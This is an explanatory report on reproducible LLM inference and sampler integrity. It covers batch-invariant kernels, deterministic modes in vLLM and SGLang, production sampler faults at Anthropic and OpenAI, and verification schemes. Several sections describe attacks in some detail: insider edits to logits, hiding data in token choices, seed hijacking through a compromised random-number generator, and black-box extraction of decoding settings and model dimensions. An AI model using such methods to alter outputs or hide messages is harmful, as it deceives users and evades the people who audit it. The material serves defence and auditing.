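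Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the groups instead of their number. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form three full groups and one of 232, however many cores are free. The software also writes new tokens into the key-value cache before attention starts, so the grouping does not depend on which tokens were already there. A token then gets the same result whether the server processed the text in one pass or one token at a time, so a checker can recompute a finished text in a single prefill pass and expect an exact match.

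To measure the overall slowdown, the lab requested 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. The lab had not tried hard to optimise the code. Because the answers were short, the test is also a poor guide to the slowdown on long documents, where attention takes up more of the time.

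### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both engines now offer a deterministic mode based on this work that an operator turns on with a single setting. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes its mode as beta. The mode supports NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, three generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs that can run Triton. An earlier version of the page listed an H100-class GPU as the minimum. The developers have validated the mode on models including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-OSS, and many from the Qwen and Llama families. They warn that results on several GPUs may still depend on batch size for models with unusual dimensions, although none of the validated models has this problem.

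SGLang supports its deterministic mode on NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei Ascend hardware, with some restrictions. For example, operators must turn off prefix caching if they use FlashInfer's attention kernels, but not if they use the FlashAttention 3 or Triton kernels.

An operator should still test batch-invariant mode on the actual machine. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compares greedy text generated with and without speculative decoding. The two outputs should have matched with batch invariance on, but they sometimes differed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, though the test passed on other hardware. The L4 was too old for vLLM's original requirement but meets the current one.

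vLLM's documentation gives no figure for the slowdown. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured both modes while developing a faster alternative. Their results appear below with the earlier ones.

| Source | Engine and model | Cost of the deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | modified vLLM, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 62% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang 0.5.3rc0, Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | 24–36% lower throughput |
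| Xin and colleagues | newer SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 | 39–49% higher median latency |
| Xin and colleagues | newer SGLang, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 1.59–6.34 times the latency per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM 0.26.0, the same two models, four H100s | 2.83–10.3 times the latency per token |

The largest slowdown multiples overstate how much the arithmetic itself slows inference, because they come from heavily loaded servers where the ordinary engine could keep up but requests queued up in the slower deterministic mode. Gond and colleagues saw the same effect in the older SGLang, where the deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests a second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18 requests a second.

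The throughput loss from deterministic inference has shrunk as the engines have improved. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast on their newer version as on the one Gond and colleagues had used. On ShareGPT, a collection of chat requests, the loss for Llama-3.1-8B was 36% in the older test, and the newer figures imply about 17%.

Determinism did not reduce accuracy in tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. The model solved about 94% of them in both SGLang's ordinary mode and its deterministic mode. Each mode was tested at three levels of load. Changing the load altered the text of 790 answers and the final result of 33 in ordinary mode, but altered none in deterministic mode.

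### Keeping the fast kernels

Both engines' deterministic modes replace many fast kernels with a few whose results don't depend on the batch. Xin and colleagues argue that this is often unnecessary, since many fast kernels already give a request the same result in any batch. The variation arises because the engine chooses the kernel and its settings based on batch size, so fixing that choice would be enough to remove it.

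The source code doesn't show which choices affect the output bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, all 18 tuned expert-layer configurations produced the same bits as SGLang's conservative one. For a different model, two attention tile widths produced different values for 31 of 32 log probabilities. Detent therefore analyses the code that makes the choices and finds the smallest set of values it must freeze to stop the batch from influencing those choices. In the attention code for Llama-3.1-70B, only three of the 26 selected settings depended on the batch. Detent then tests permitted values on sample traffic and keeps the fastest combination for as long as the server runs.

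Detent's typical latency per token was 8 to 11% above that of the ordinary engines on the two larger models. The researchers tested it by repeating a request under 26 sets of conditions, varying its neighbours, its position in the batch and the amount of cached text, and comparing the exact log probabilities of the first 16 tokens. Detent passed every test, while ordinary SGLang failed nine with Llama-3.1-70B and five with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

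The speed depends on how closely the traffic matches the sample used for tuning. Settings tuned for short chats made one long-document workload take 4.17 times as long. Changing the settings may also change the text, so a record of the output has to include the settings.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, also reports low overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one of its models, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout the system. For attention during decode, the system uses two kernels instead of the usual split, and the report calls the remaining overhead negligible. This is DeepSeek's assessment of its own model and code.

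Another approach leaves the kernels unchanged and controls the shape of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) processes each prompt on its own and pads every decode batch to a fixed number of rows. The GPU wastes some work on the padding, but the fixed shape keeps the order of additions the same.

Gond and colleagues let the server generate text at full speed and check it before releasing it to the user. Their system, LLM-42, collects a fixed number of new tokens, typically 32 to 64, and recomputes them in one pass of fixed shape, which keeps the order of additions the same. Suppose the server has generated three tokens. If the checking pass produces the same three, the server releases them along with a fourth token from that pass. If the second token differs, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the token from the checking pass, and discards the third. It also overwrites the cache with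 the values from the checking pass, because a small error left there could change a later token.

Checking longer windows takes less work per token but wastes more work after a mismatch. The server had to regenerate about 7% of its tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together.

LLM-42's main advantage is that most of the slowdown falls only on the requests that need determinism. In one test, 11 requests ran at once, and one of them had to be deterministic. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11 and produced 415 tokens a second, compared with 931 for the ordinary engine. LLM-42 produced 911.

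The comparison changes when every request must be deterministic. Gond and colleagues still found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one offline workload, but *CoRun* found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues ported LLM-42 to the newer SGLang and measured a median response time 3.9 to 5.1 times that of Detent. The improvement in SGLang's deterministic mode probably explains part of the disagreement. LLM-42 also cannot share cached prefixes between requests, and its checking passes briefly pause all other work on the server.

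All these methods assume that a request's correct result doesn't depend on other users' text. Expert capacity limits break that assumption, and 8-bit arithmetic can too. Some servers scale all the numbers in a batch by a common factor before rounding them to 8 bits, so one user's text can affect the rounding of another's. Xin and colleagues note that, to be batch-invariant, a server must use either a fixed scale or a separate scale for each token.

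### When the sampler and the trainer agree

Much of the demand for exact reproducibility comes from reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each adjustment uses the probability the model assigned to every token in the answer. An inference engine usually generates the answers while a separate training program recomputes the probabilities, and rounding makes the two sets of probabilities differ. As a result, the trainer updates its model as if that model had generated the text, when the text actually came from a slightly different one.

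Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways. In the first run, it ignored the mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities, and the model's reward collapsed around step 318. In the second, it used importance weighting, which scales each token's influence by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. Training went smoothly, and the KL divergence, which measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, stayed at about 0.001 with occasional spikes. In the third, the lab made the sampler and trainer produce bitwise identical probabilities, so the divergence was exactly zero, and training again went smoothly.

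Exact agreement therefore prevented the collapse, but so did the statistical correction. Xin and colleagues report a similar result on a training recipe already known to fail in BF16. In a single run with ordinary SGLang, the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps. In a single run with matching kernels, it kept rising and reached 0.843 by the end.

These experiments also bear on auditing, because the trainer recomputes the probabilities of text that another program wrote, much as a checker would. Xin and colleagues did this for 512 sampled answers from each of three models, and every recomputed probability matched the original bit for bit.

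### Different numbers and types of GPU

Batch-invariant kernels do not cover a change in the number of GPUs, which regroups the sums. The kernels in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* do, by using one fixed tree of additions for every number of GPUs. With eight partial results, for example, the tree could be

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

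Two GPUs can each compute one of the outer halves, or four GPUs can each compute one pair, and the same numbers are still combined in the same order. This matters in reinforcement learning because the inference engine often spreads a model over several GPUs while the trainer divides its work differently.

A fixed tree doesn't remove differences between types of GPU. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, reduces the effect of every kind of rounding difference. It stores the weights in 16 bits but converts them to FP32 for the calculations. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters then take up about 16 gigabytes, instead of the 32 they would need in FP32. The calculations are still done in FP32, which is much slower than 16-bit arithmetic on modern GPUs.

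Like the FP32 runs described earlier, LayerCast makes differences rare but doesn't eliminate them, so a checker using it can't treat every mismatch as proof of a fault. However, it reduces differences caused by changing GPUs, which the engines' deterministic modes don't cover.

### What the sampler has to hold fixed

Reproducible output requires a sampler that doesn't depend on the batch, even when the logits are identical. According to Gond and colleagues, SGLang replaced PyTorch's standard sampling function because each request needs its own random numbers. The new function computes Gumbel noise from a hash of the seed. In deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 for any request that doesn't set its own. Two users who send the same prompt and settings without a seed will therefore get the same answer, and anyone who wants several different answers has to supply different seeds.

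Xin and colleagues found that other requests could change seeded output even in SGLang's deterministic mode. The output stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but adding a single greedy or top-p request changed it in all 20 conditions they tested. One likely reason is that the engine chooses its sampling routine for the whole batch. Detent avoids the problem in its training runs by accepting only seeded temperature sampling.

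Tests of greedy decoding, or of batches in which every request has the same settings, would not have revealed this fault, so a claim of determinism based only on such tests could be wrong. A customer who relied on the seed could have found a mismatch and suspected tampering when the cause was another customer's choice of top-p.

The sampler also needs a fixed rule for ties. At temperature zero, SGLang returns whichever of the tied tokens comes first in the vocabulary. Ties can matter in random sampling too. Suppose top-k is 2, token A ranks first, and B and C tie for second. One sorting routine may keep A and B while another keeps A and C, so the same random numbers can produce different tokens. The filters must also run in the same order each time. A software update can change any of these rules, so the record of an output should include the exact version of the sampler's code.

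### The EigenAI test

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens et al., 2026) describes a service under development at Eigen Labs that uses exact reproducibility to settle disputes about money. An operator runs a request and publishes a signed receipt and an encrypted copy of the request and output. Anyone can demand a rerun within a set period. If a committee of verifiers finds that the output bytes differ, the operator loses a deposit. The request specifies the software package, GPU type, driver version, sampling policy and seed, because changing any of them could change the output.

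The researchers tested the system on two separate H100 machines with 1,000 prompts covering summarisation, reasoning and programming. They used software built on llama.cpp, an open-source inference program. They hashed the prompt, logits and tokens from each run, which gives a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. They also report that results matched exactly when the number of GPUs changed. If the software placed whole layers on each GPU, as llama.cpp does by default, that test would not have split any sums between GPUs.

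An A100 and an H100 never produced matching hashes. Their logits differed by about 0.0000001, far less than the median shift of 0.063 that Cooper and colleagues found between GPUs in BF16, so the smaller figure should not be assumed for an ordinary BF16 server. A difference this small would rarely change the text. If the share of near ties keeps shrinking in proportion to the gap, as it did in Cooper and colleagues' data, a 1,000-token answer would change about once in 200,000 runs. The hashes would still differ every time because they include the logits. Alves and colleagues therefore require the operator and the verifier to use the same type of GPU.

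The experiment is good evidence that two machines with the same hardware and software can agree exactly. It is weaker evidence about busy servers, because the reported tests varied the machine and the number of GPUs but not the load. The researchers report that their kernels run at 95 to 98% of the speed of cuBLAS, but this figure is for individual operations rather than a full server. They have a commercial interest in the result, because their service depends on honest operators never producing a mismatch.

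During the project's testing, faulty memory made some outputs vary, a problem that no kernel can fix. The team now requires operators to turn on error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs many such faults. Without it, an honest operator could lose a deposit because of a bad memory chip.

### Reproducing a fault

A sampler can be wrong or maliciously altered and still pass every test of this kind. In the four-token example from earlier, suppose someone edits the sampler to subtract 0.2 from A's logit. Greedy decoding then returns B instead of A on every run, at every batch size and on every machine with the same code, so 10,000 hashes would match. The pseudocode that leaves out a logarithm is just as repeatable, since it always picks the same token for a given seed.

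Rerunning the provider's own software can't expose a fault in its sampler. EigenAI's verifiers run the same approved package as the operator, so they can catch an operator who secretly uses something else. But if the approved package contains the altered sampler, they will reproduce its output exactly and approve it. To find the error, someone has to compute the tokens with a separate sampler that follows the declared procedure.

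## How can decoding code change what a user receives?

A faulty sampler can make a model's answers worse for days or weeks before anyone identifies the cause. The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, whose *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded some of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. One fault was in the sampler and grew out of a problem that Anthropic's engineers had patched eight months earlier.

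### The missing top token

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and the sampler fault arose on the TPUs. The models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits each of them across tens of chips or more, which compute different parts of the probability calculation. To apply top-p, which Anthropic typically sets at 0.99 or 0.999, the sampler has to sort probabilities stored across many chips.

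In December 2024, the engineers found that the TPU sampler occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the token that greedy decoding should return. They added a workaround for that case and found the cause later.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude's next-token probabilities are in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into TPU instructions, is therefore allowed by default to convert some operations to FP32 to save time. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed.

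Anthropic gives no numerical example, but a simplified one shows how the most likely token can be dropped. If that token has a probability of 0.4512, BF16 rounds it to about 0.45117. When one operation computes the highest probability in FP32 and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high, the top token misses the cutoff by about 0.00003. Using either precision for both operations would have avoided the error.

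In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed the mismatch. (The postmortem gives the date as both 25 and 26 August.) The engineers believed they had dealt with the root cause, so they removed the December workaround. Removing it exposed a different error.

The sampler found the most probable tokens with approximate top-k, an operation that saves time by allowing mistakes among the least probable tokens. Such mistakes should hardly affect the text. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and left out the most probable token.

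Losing the top token does the most damage when its probability is highest. In the four-token example, a sampler that lost A would usually pick B, which was almost as likely. But if the lost token had a probability of 0.99, the sampler must choose from tokens that share the remaining 1%. In the middle of a name or a line of computer code, nearly all of those would be mistakes.

The error came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The code gave correct results when the engineers ran it on an ordinary processor (a CPU). Anthropic attributes the error to the compiler, so someone reading only the sampler's source code might have found nothing wrong. To catch a fault like this, a checker has to test tokens that the running system produced.

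Anthropic confirmed that the error affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It later noticed user complaints about Opus 3 that matched the same error, and rolled back the change for that model on 12 September. The engineers could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4, but they suspected it had affected some requests and rolled back the change there too. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which no longer had a heavy performance penalty, and moved some more operations to FP32.

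The repair also slightly changed correct output. Anthropic warned that exact top-k may include or exclude different tokens near the top-p threshold, and that a few users might want to adjust their top-p setting. Someone checking a text from that period therefore needs to know which version of the sampler produced it, even if the error did not affect the request.

### Two other faults in the same weeks

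The other two faults overlapped with this one in time but had different causes.

| Fault | Where it arose | Claude models | Start (2025) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate top-k | sampler, as compiled for TPUs | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | rollbacks from 4 September, then exact top-k |
| Token corruption | misconfigured speed optimisation on TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | rollback by 2 September |
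| Misrouted requests | routing, outside decoding | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | corrected routing from 4 September |

The token corruption occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who wrote in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the error arose in the forward pass or in the sampler. If the probabilities were wrong before they reached the sampler, a correct sampler would have picked the same strange tokens.

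Anthropic's first public notice, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, covered 56.5 hours of degraded output from Opus 4.1, on dates that match the token corruption. Anthropic described the symptoms as "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling" and attributed them to a rollout of the inference stack, the software that serves the model. A customer could not have told from the notice which part of the system had failed.

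The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for texts of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. The share rose after a routine change to load balancing on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got far more bad answers than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

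The sampler on the wrong server may have chosen every token correctly from the logits it received, so a check based on that server's configuration could have passed the whole text. Detecting this kind of fault requires knowing which configuration should have handled the request.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests, makes spot checks, and tries the change on a small share of users. None of these checks caught the faults. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not change the final answer that a benchmark scores. It also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

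Random variation in a benchmark score can hide a fault that affected users would notice. As a rough example, suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, and the model answers 70% of those requests correctly instead of 90%. The average score then falls by only 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by about 0.95 points.

User reports didn't reveal a cause either. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples and reproduce the errors.

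The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of the software from broken ones, and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

Checking individual tokens would have avoided much of the noise. If a greedy sampler doesn't choose a token whose logit is clearly the highest, that alone justifies an investigation, even if the final answer is correct. But a checker can only detect this by recomputing the logits.

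### Faults in other services and engines

An earlier incident at OpenAI also involved the step that chooses tokens. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began producing nonsensical word sequences. OpenAI traced the problem to an optimisation that made GPU kernels return wrong results in certain configurations, so the model picked slightly wrong token numbers. Like Anthropic's top-k error, the failure depended on the hardware setup, so a test on a different setup could have passed.

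A fault in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, was much harder to notice. After weeks of complaints about declining quality, OpenAI formed a team to investigate, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports its findings. The team found a bug in constrained sampling, the technique of ruling out tokens that would break a required format. The bug led to token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes switched languages partway through a sentence. In the published example, an English explanation of some code ends in Korean. The team estimated that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

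This shows how a sampler error can affect later logits even when the model computes them correctly. After an odd token, the model's next prediction may be a reasonable continuation of text it would never have generated on its own. A checker who recomputes the logits from the finished text will find nothing wrong with the later tokens. The evidence is at the earlier position, where the constraint wrongly removed or allowed a token.

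Foreign words in an answer do not identify the cause, since they came from wrong probabilities at Anthropic and a faulty constraint at OpenAI. The Codex team made progress after it improved its feedback command, which let engineers trace a particular bad conversation to the hardware that had run it. The investigation also found slightly worse results on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed from service.

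Red Hat's *Bug 2497515 (CVE-2026-54234)* (2026) describes an error in vLLM's speculative decoding, in versions before 0.24.0. The error is in the rejection sampler, the code that decides which draft tokens to keep. A combination of valid requests can trigger it when the sampler produces a replacement for a rejected token, and anyone who can send requests to the server can do this. Red Hat classes the error as a denial-of-service flaw, which means it can stop the service from working, and does not list altered text as a risk.

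Replacing a rejected token is a delicate step even when nothing crashes. If the full model gives token x a probability of p(x) and the draft model gives it q(x), the standard method accepts a proposed x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

When the sampler in speculative decoding rejects a token proposed by the draft model, it draws the replacement only from tokens that the full model rates higher than the draft model does. It picks among them in proportion to p(x) − q(x), where p is the full model's probability and q is the draft model's. Suppose the draft model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The full model gives A only 0.459, so the sampler accepts a proposed A about 77% of the time and chooses every replacement from B, C and D. If the code mistakenly drew replacements from the full model's ordinary probabilities, A's overall chance would rise from 46%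 to 52%. Each token would still look plausible, and only a replay or a large statistical test would reveal the mistake.

Comments in vLLM's source code point to smaller problems. In an earlier version, vLLM's developers had switched off a fast sampler for AMD's GPUs because of an unexplained "accuracy issue". They also left FlashInfer's sampler off by default on NVIDIA's GPUs and used a log message to advise operators to verify its accuracy on their own workloads before turning it on. vLLM's current code uses both again on supported hardware. It still avoids one compiled routine on PowerPC processors, where the function that finds the largest value returns wrong results. For other CPUs, the developers changed how the sampler generates random numbers to avoid what they call a "wrapping-window bias". These precautions don't prove that users received bad text.

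On AMD gfx1250 GPUs, vLLM's current code generates one set of random noise and applies it to every request in a batch when none of them has its own seed or uses top-k or top-p. Two identical requests that go through the same steps together should therefore produce the same text, so a user who asks for several independent answers could get copies. Each token in each answer still has the right probability, so checking answers one at a time would not reveal the problem.

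The AMD code also switches to PyTorch's sampling routine if the faster library fails to load or compile, and records the switch only as a warning in the server's log. Two servers with the same version of vLLM can therefore run different samplers.

### Providers and insiders

Someone who wants to change the output can use the same parts of the code where these accidents happened. Their access determines what they can change and who could catch them.

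A provider can save more money by serving a smaller or quantized model than by altering the sampler, but changing the decoding code can also cut costs. Speculative decoding saves time only when the full model accepts the draft model's tokens, so a provider could loosen the acceptance test. Suppose that, at temperature zero, the draft model proposes token B but the full model gives token A a slightly larger logit. A correct test rejects B, but a test that accepts any token within 0.5 of the largest logit keeps it. The draft model then writes more of the text, while the customer pays for the full model. If the provider discloses the looser test, it is a declared setting and does not breach decoding integrity.

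A provider that charges a flat fee could also shorten its answers by raising the logit of the end-of-text token, and to the customer the model would seem to have become more concise. If D were that token in the four-token example, adding 1 to its logit would raise its probability from 2.3% to 6.0%. If those probabilities applied at every step, the average answer would shrink from 44 tokens to 17. Real models give the end token very different probabilities at different points, so this example only illustrates how large an effect a small adjustment can have.

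Customers do suspect providers of doing this. Anthropic's postmortem states that the company never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical detail makes its account of the three faults credible but cannot establish this broader claim, because outsiders have no record of the settings behind each answer. The Codex team likewise reported no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but this is also a company's finding about its own service.

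An insider is an employee or contractor who changes the code or its settings without the company's approval. The motive might be sabotage, a bribe to favour some product, or the theft of data through messages hidden in the choice of tokens. The edit can be tiny, as in the earlier example, where subtracting 0.2 from one token's logit reversed a greedy choice on every run. An insider could also restrict the change to one customer or one topic so that general tests would not detect it.

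Random checks seldom catch a rare change. If tampering affects a fraction f of requests and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered request is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects 0.25% of requests, a sample of 1,000 requests has about a 92% chance of including an affected one. The chance is under 10% if tampering affects one request in 10,000, and the auditor would need about 30,000 requests to reach 95%. The check must also recognise the altered text to detect the tampering.

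Catching an insider is in one respect easier than catching a dishonest provider. The company wants to find the insider and already holds the weights, the logs and the approved code, so it can recompute a sample of outputs on a machine the insider cannot reach. When the provider is the suspect, it also supplies the logs, so the verifier needs an independent reason to believe them.

### Compromised software and the seed-hijacking claim

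An outside attacker may not need an account at the provider. Inference engines depend on many other packages, including PyTorch and libraries of GPU routines, and often install them as ready-made binary files. Someone who inserts malicious code into one package can reach every operator and verifier who installs it. In 2024, an attacker inserted malicious code into XZ Utils, a widely used data-compression tool.

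*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (Ziyang You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this threat to the random numbers used to choose each token. The attacker has compromised the random-number code inside an inference engine and can access the running program's memory and see the token probabilities, but does not change the model's weights, the prompt or the logits. In tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, the attack forced the exact tokens intended in 538 of 540 trials (99.6%), across nine combinations of temperature and top-p. The paper also reports success in every trial on four newer models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions or to reason.

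The paper is right that safety training cannot protect against this, though several of its other claims are weaker. Training changes the probabilities, but an attacker who controls the draw can select any token whose probability is large enough for the computer to represent.

The researchers' claim about which systems are at risk is wrong for NVIDIA GPUs. They state that PyTorch, Hugging Face's Transformers, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA's inference engine) all use a generator called Mersenne Twister by default, and they stress how predictable it is. *Generator*, a page of PyTorch's documentation, shows that PyTorch's built-in random functions use a different algorithm, Philox, on those GPUs. In *Pytorch Random Number Generation Algorithm*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, a contributor notes that developers removed an older GPU version of Mersenne Twister and left Philox as the only option.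 vLLM's ordinary GPU sampler gets its noise from PyTorch, and its main CPU sampler uses another algorithm, SplitMix64. The claim may hold for PyTorch's own generator on CPUs, but providers run large models mostly on GPUs and similar chips.

The mistake makes little difference to the danger, because the attack doesn't depend on a weak generator. You et al. acknowledge that even a cryptographic generator, whose output nobody can feasibly predict, would not help against an attacker who can replace the code that supplies its numbers. Philox would not help against such an attacker either.

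An attacker whose code can read the token probabilities and interfere with the running program could probably also use simpler methods, such as replacing the chosen token after the draw, altering the logits before it, or editing the finished text. The 99.6% success rate confirms that the researchers' program works once it has this access. The experiments don't test how easily an attacker could get into a real service, which is the difficult part.

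The researchers present stealth as their method's advantage and say it can't be detected by checks on weights, inputs, logits or perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a model). They report no experiment using such a detector. Leaving the weights and logits unchanged does evade a check limited to those, but swapping the token after the draw would evade it too. The claim about perplexity is doubtful, because forcing unlikely tokens makes the text more surprising. If five particular tokens each have a probability of one in 1,000, a correct sampler would produce them in a row about once in a million billion attempts. An attacker who chose only likely tokens would be harder to notice but would have less control over the text. If a record of the seed exists, a verifier with a clean copy of the generator can also work out which token each draw should have selected.

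### Would quantum random numbers help?

As a defence, You and colleagues propose using random numbers from a hardware card that measures quantum fluctuations of light, which nobody can predict before the measurement. In a separate test with 100 trials for each setup, the attack succeeded every time against the ordinary generator and never against the quantum numbers. With the card, the typical delay per token rose by 0.6%, but the 95th-percentile delay rose by 59%, to 21.3 milliseconds.

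The test shows that an attack on one source of random numbers fails once the sampler uses another. Any other generator that the attacker had not compromised should have worked too. The tested sampler also read its numbers from a file instead of taking them from the card as it ran. The researchers had generated 50 million values in advance and saved them in a 400-megabyte file, and the sampler read one per token. An attacker could learn the upcoming numbers by reading that file, or replace them by changing the code that reads it. The researchers argue that tampering with the card is harder than changing a software library because it requires access to the hardware or its driver. That protects the numbers inside the card, but ordinary software still has to carry them to the sampler.

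Quantum random numbers also make replay harder. They have no seed, so a verifier cannot regenerate them and would need a stored copy of every value. The researchers' file uses eight bytes per value, so a 1,000-token answer would need about eight kilobytes if the sampler drew one value per token. But vLLM's sampler usually draws a value for every token in the vocabulary at each step. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the same answer would need about a gigabyte.

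Even a complete copy of the quantum numbers would be weak evidence if the provider made it. A dishonest provider could choose values after the fact that fit the tokens it wanted to send, and the verifier couldn't tell them from real measurements. A seed that the customer chose, or that the provider committed to before the request arrived, prevents this because it fixes every later number. If an attacker has compromised the sampler, replacing the seeded generator with quantum numbers could therefore remove the evidence that would have exposed the attack.

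## What can outsiders learn from tokens, probabilities and timing?

A correctly working server still leaks information, even if no one has changed its code or hidden anything in its text. A customer who sends the same prompt many times can work out settings the provider never published. Someone on the same network can sometimes guess the subject of an encrypted conversation from the sizes of its packets. Most of these leaks come from features that make a service faster or more convenient.

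### Settings that show in the output

Companies that build products on someone else's model often keep their temperature, top-k and top-p secret, because good values are expensive to find. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) estimates that paying people to compare nine configurations could cost $63,000, and shows that a customer could recover the chosen settings for a few dollars.

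Truncation leaves a statistical trace because it sets some probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. In the four-token example, top-p 0.85 keeps only A and B, which have a total probability of 0.875, and A's probability rises from 0.459 to 0.525. Dividing A's old probability by its new one gives that total of 0.875. The total probability of the kept tokens can be slightly higher than the top-p setting, but with a real vocabulary, the tokens near the cutoff are usually much less likely than B, so the two numbers are close.

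Temperature has a different visible effect, because it stretches or shrinks the gaps between log probabilities. The gap between A and C is 1.5 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2, and dividing the first gap by the second gives the temperature, 2. Truncation doesn't change this ratio as long as both tokens are kept, since it scales both probabilities by the same factor.

On medium-sized versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, Naseh and colleagues estimated a true top-p of 0.6 as about 0.603. They needed roughly 5,000 samples to estimate top-p well and 10,000 for temperature. The hardest case, a service that combines top-k with top-p, took about 400,000 queries of five tokens each, which cost between $0.80 and $40 in total at the GPT-3 prices of the time. They tested only systems they had set up themselves. Their method needs the model's original probabilities, which a customer can get only if the service reports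 them or a similar model is available for comparison.

*Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts with many equally likely answers to infer how a service samples. If a model should name any letter of the alphabet with equal probability but only ever names ten, the sampler has probably removed the others. Top-k allows the same number of tokens after every prompt, while top-p allows a number that depends on the probabilities, so comparing prompts shows which one a service uses.

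They tested this on four open models, with k from 1 to 500, and 71 to 81% of their estimates were within five of the true value. They also report average errors of 0.9 to 2.3, which are too low to fit those percentages. For one model, a fifth of the estimates missed by at least six, which alone would make the average miss at least 1.2, but the reported average is 0.9. Positive and negative errors may have cancelled out.

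When the same researchers asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, it only ever gave 14 of the 20 numbers. Four prompts of this kind produced top-p estimates between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. Nobody outside OpenAI could check that figure. The model may simply have favoured some numbers, and the researchers had to use versions of GPT-3 as a stand-in for ChatGPT's original probabilities.

They also point out that a service that reuses seeds or returns cached answers will appear to use greedy decoding even if it samples randomly. SGLang's deterministic mode would have this effect because its requests share a default seed.

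As a defence, Naseh and colleagues suggest replacing a random tenth of the tokens with other likely ones. In their test, this raised the estimate of top-p to 0.986, when the true value was 0.9, and increased the text's perplexity by about 8%.

### What probabilities reveal about the model

Some services return the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens and accept a logit bias. Two 2024 papers showed that these features can reveal facts about the network itself.

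The leak comes from the network's last step. The network condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W · hidden state

The hidden state usually has a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens or more, so the logits can't vary freely. Suppose the four-token model had a hidden state of two numbers, and two prompts gave the logits (2.0, 1.9, 0.5, −1.0) and (1.0, 0, 1.0, 0). The logits after any other prompt would be some multiple of the first list plus some multiple of the second. In a real model whose hidden state has h numbers, h independent lists are enough to build all the others, so anyone who can collect enough complete lists can find h.

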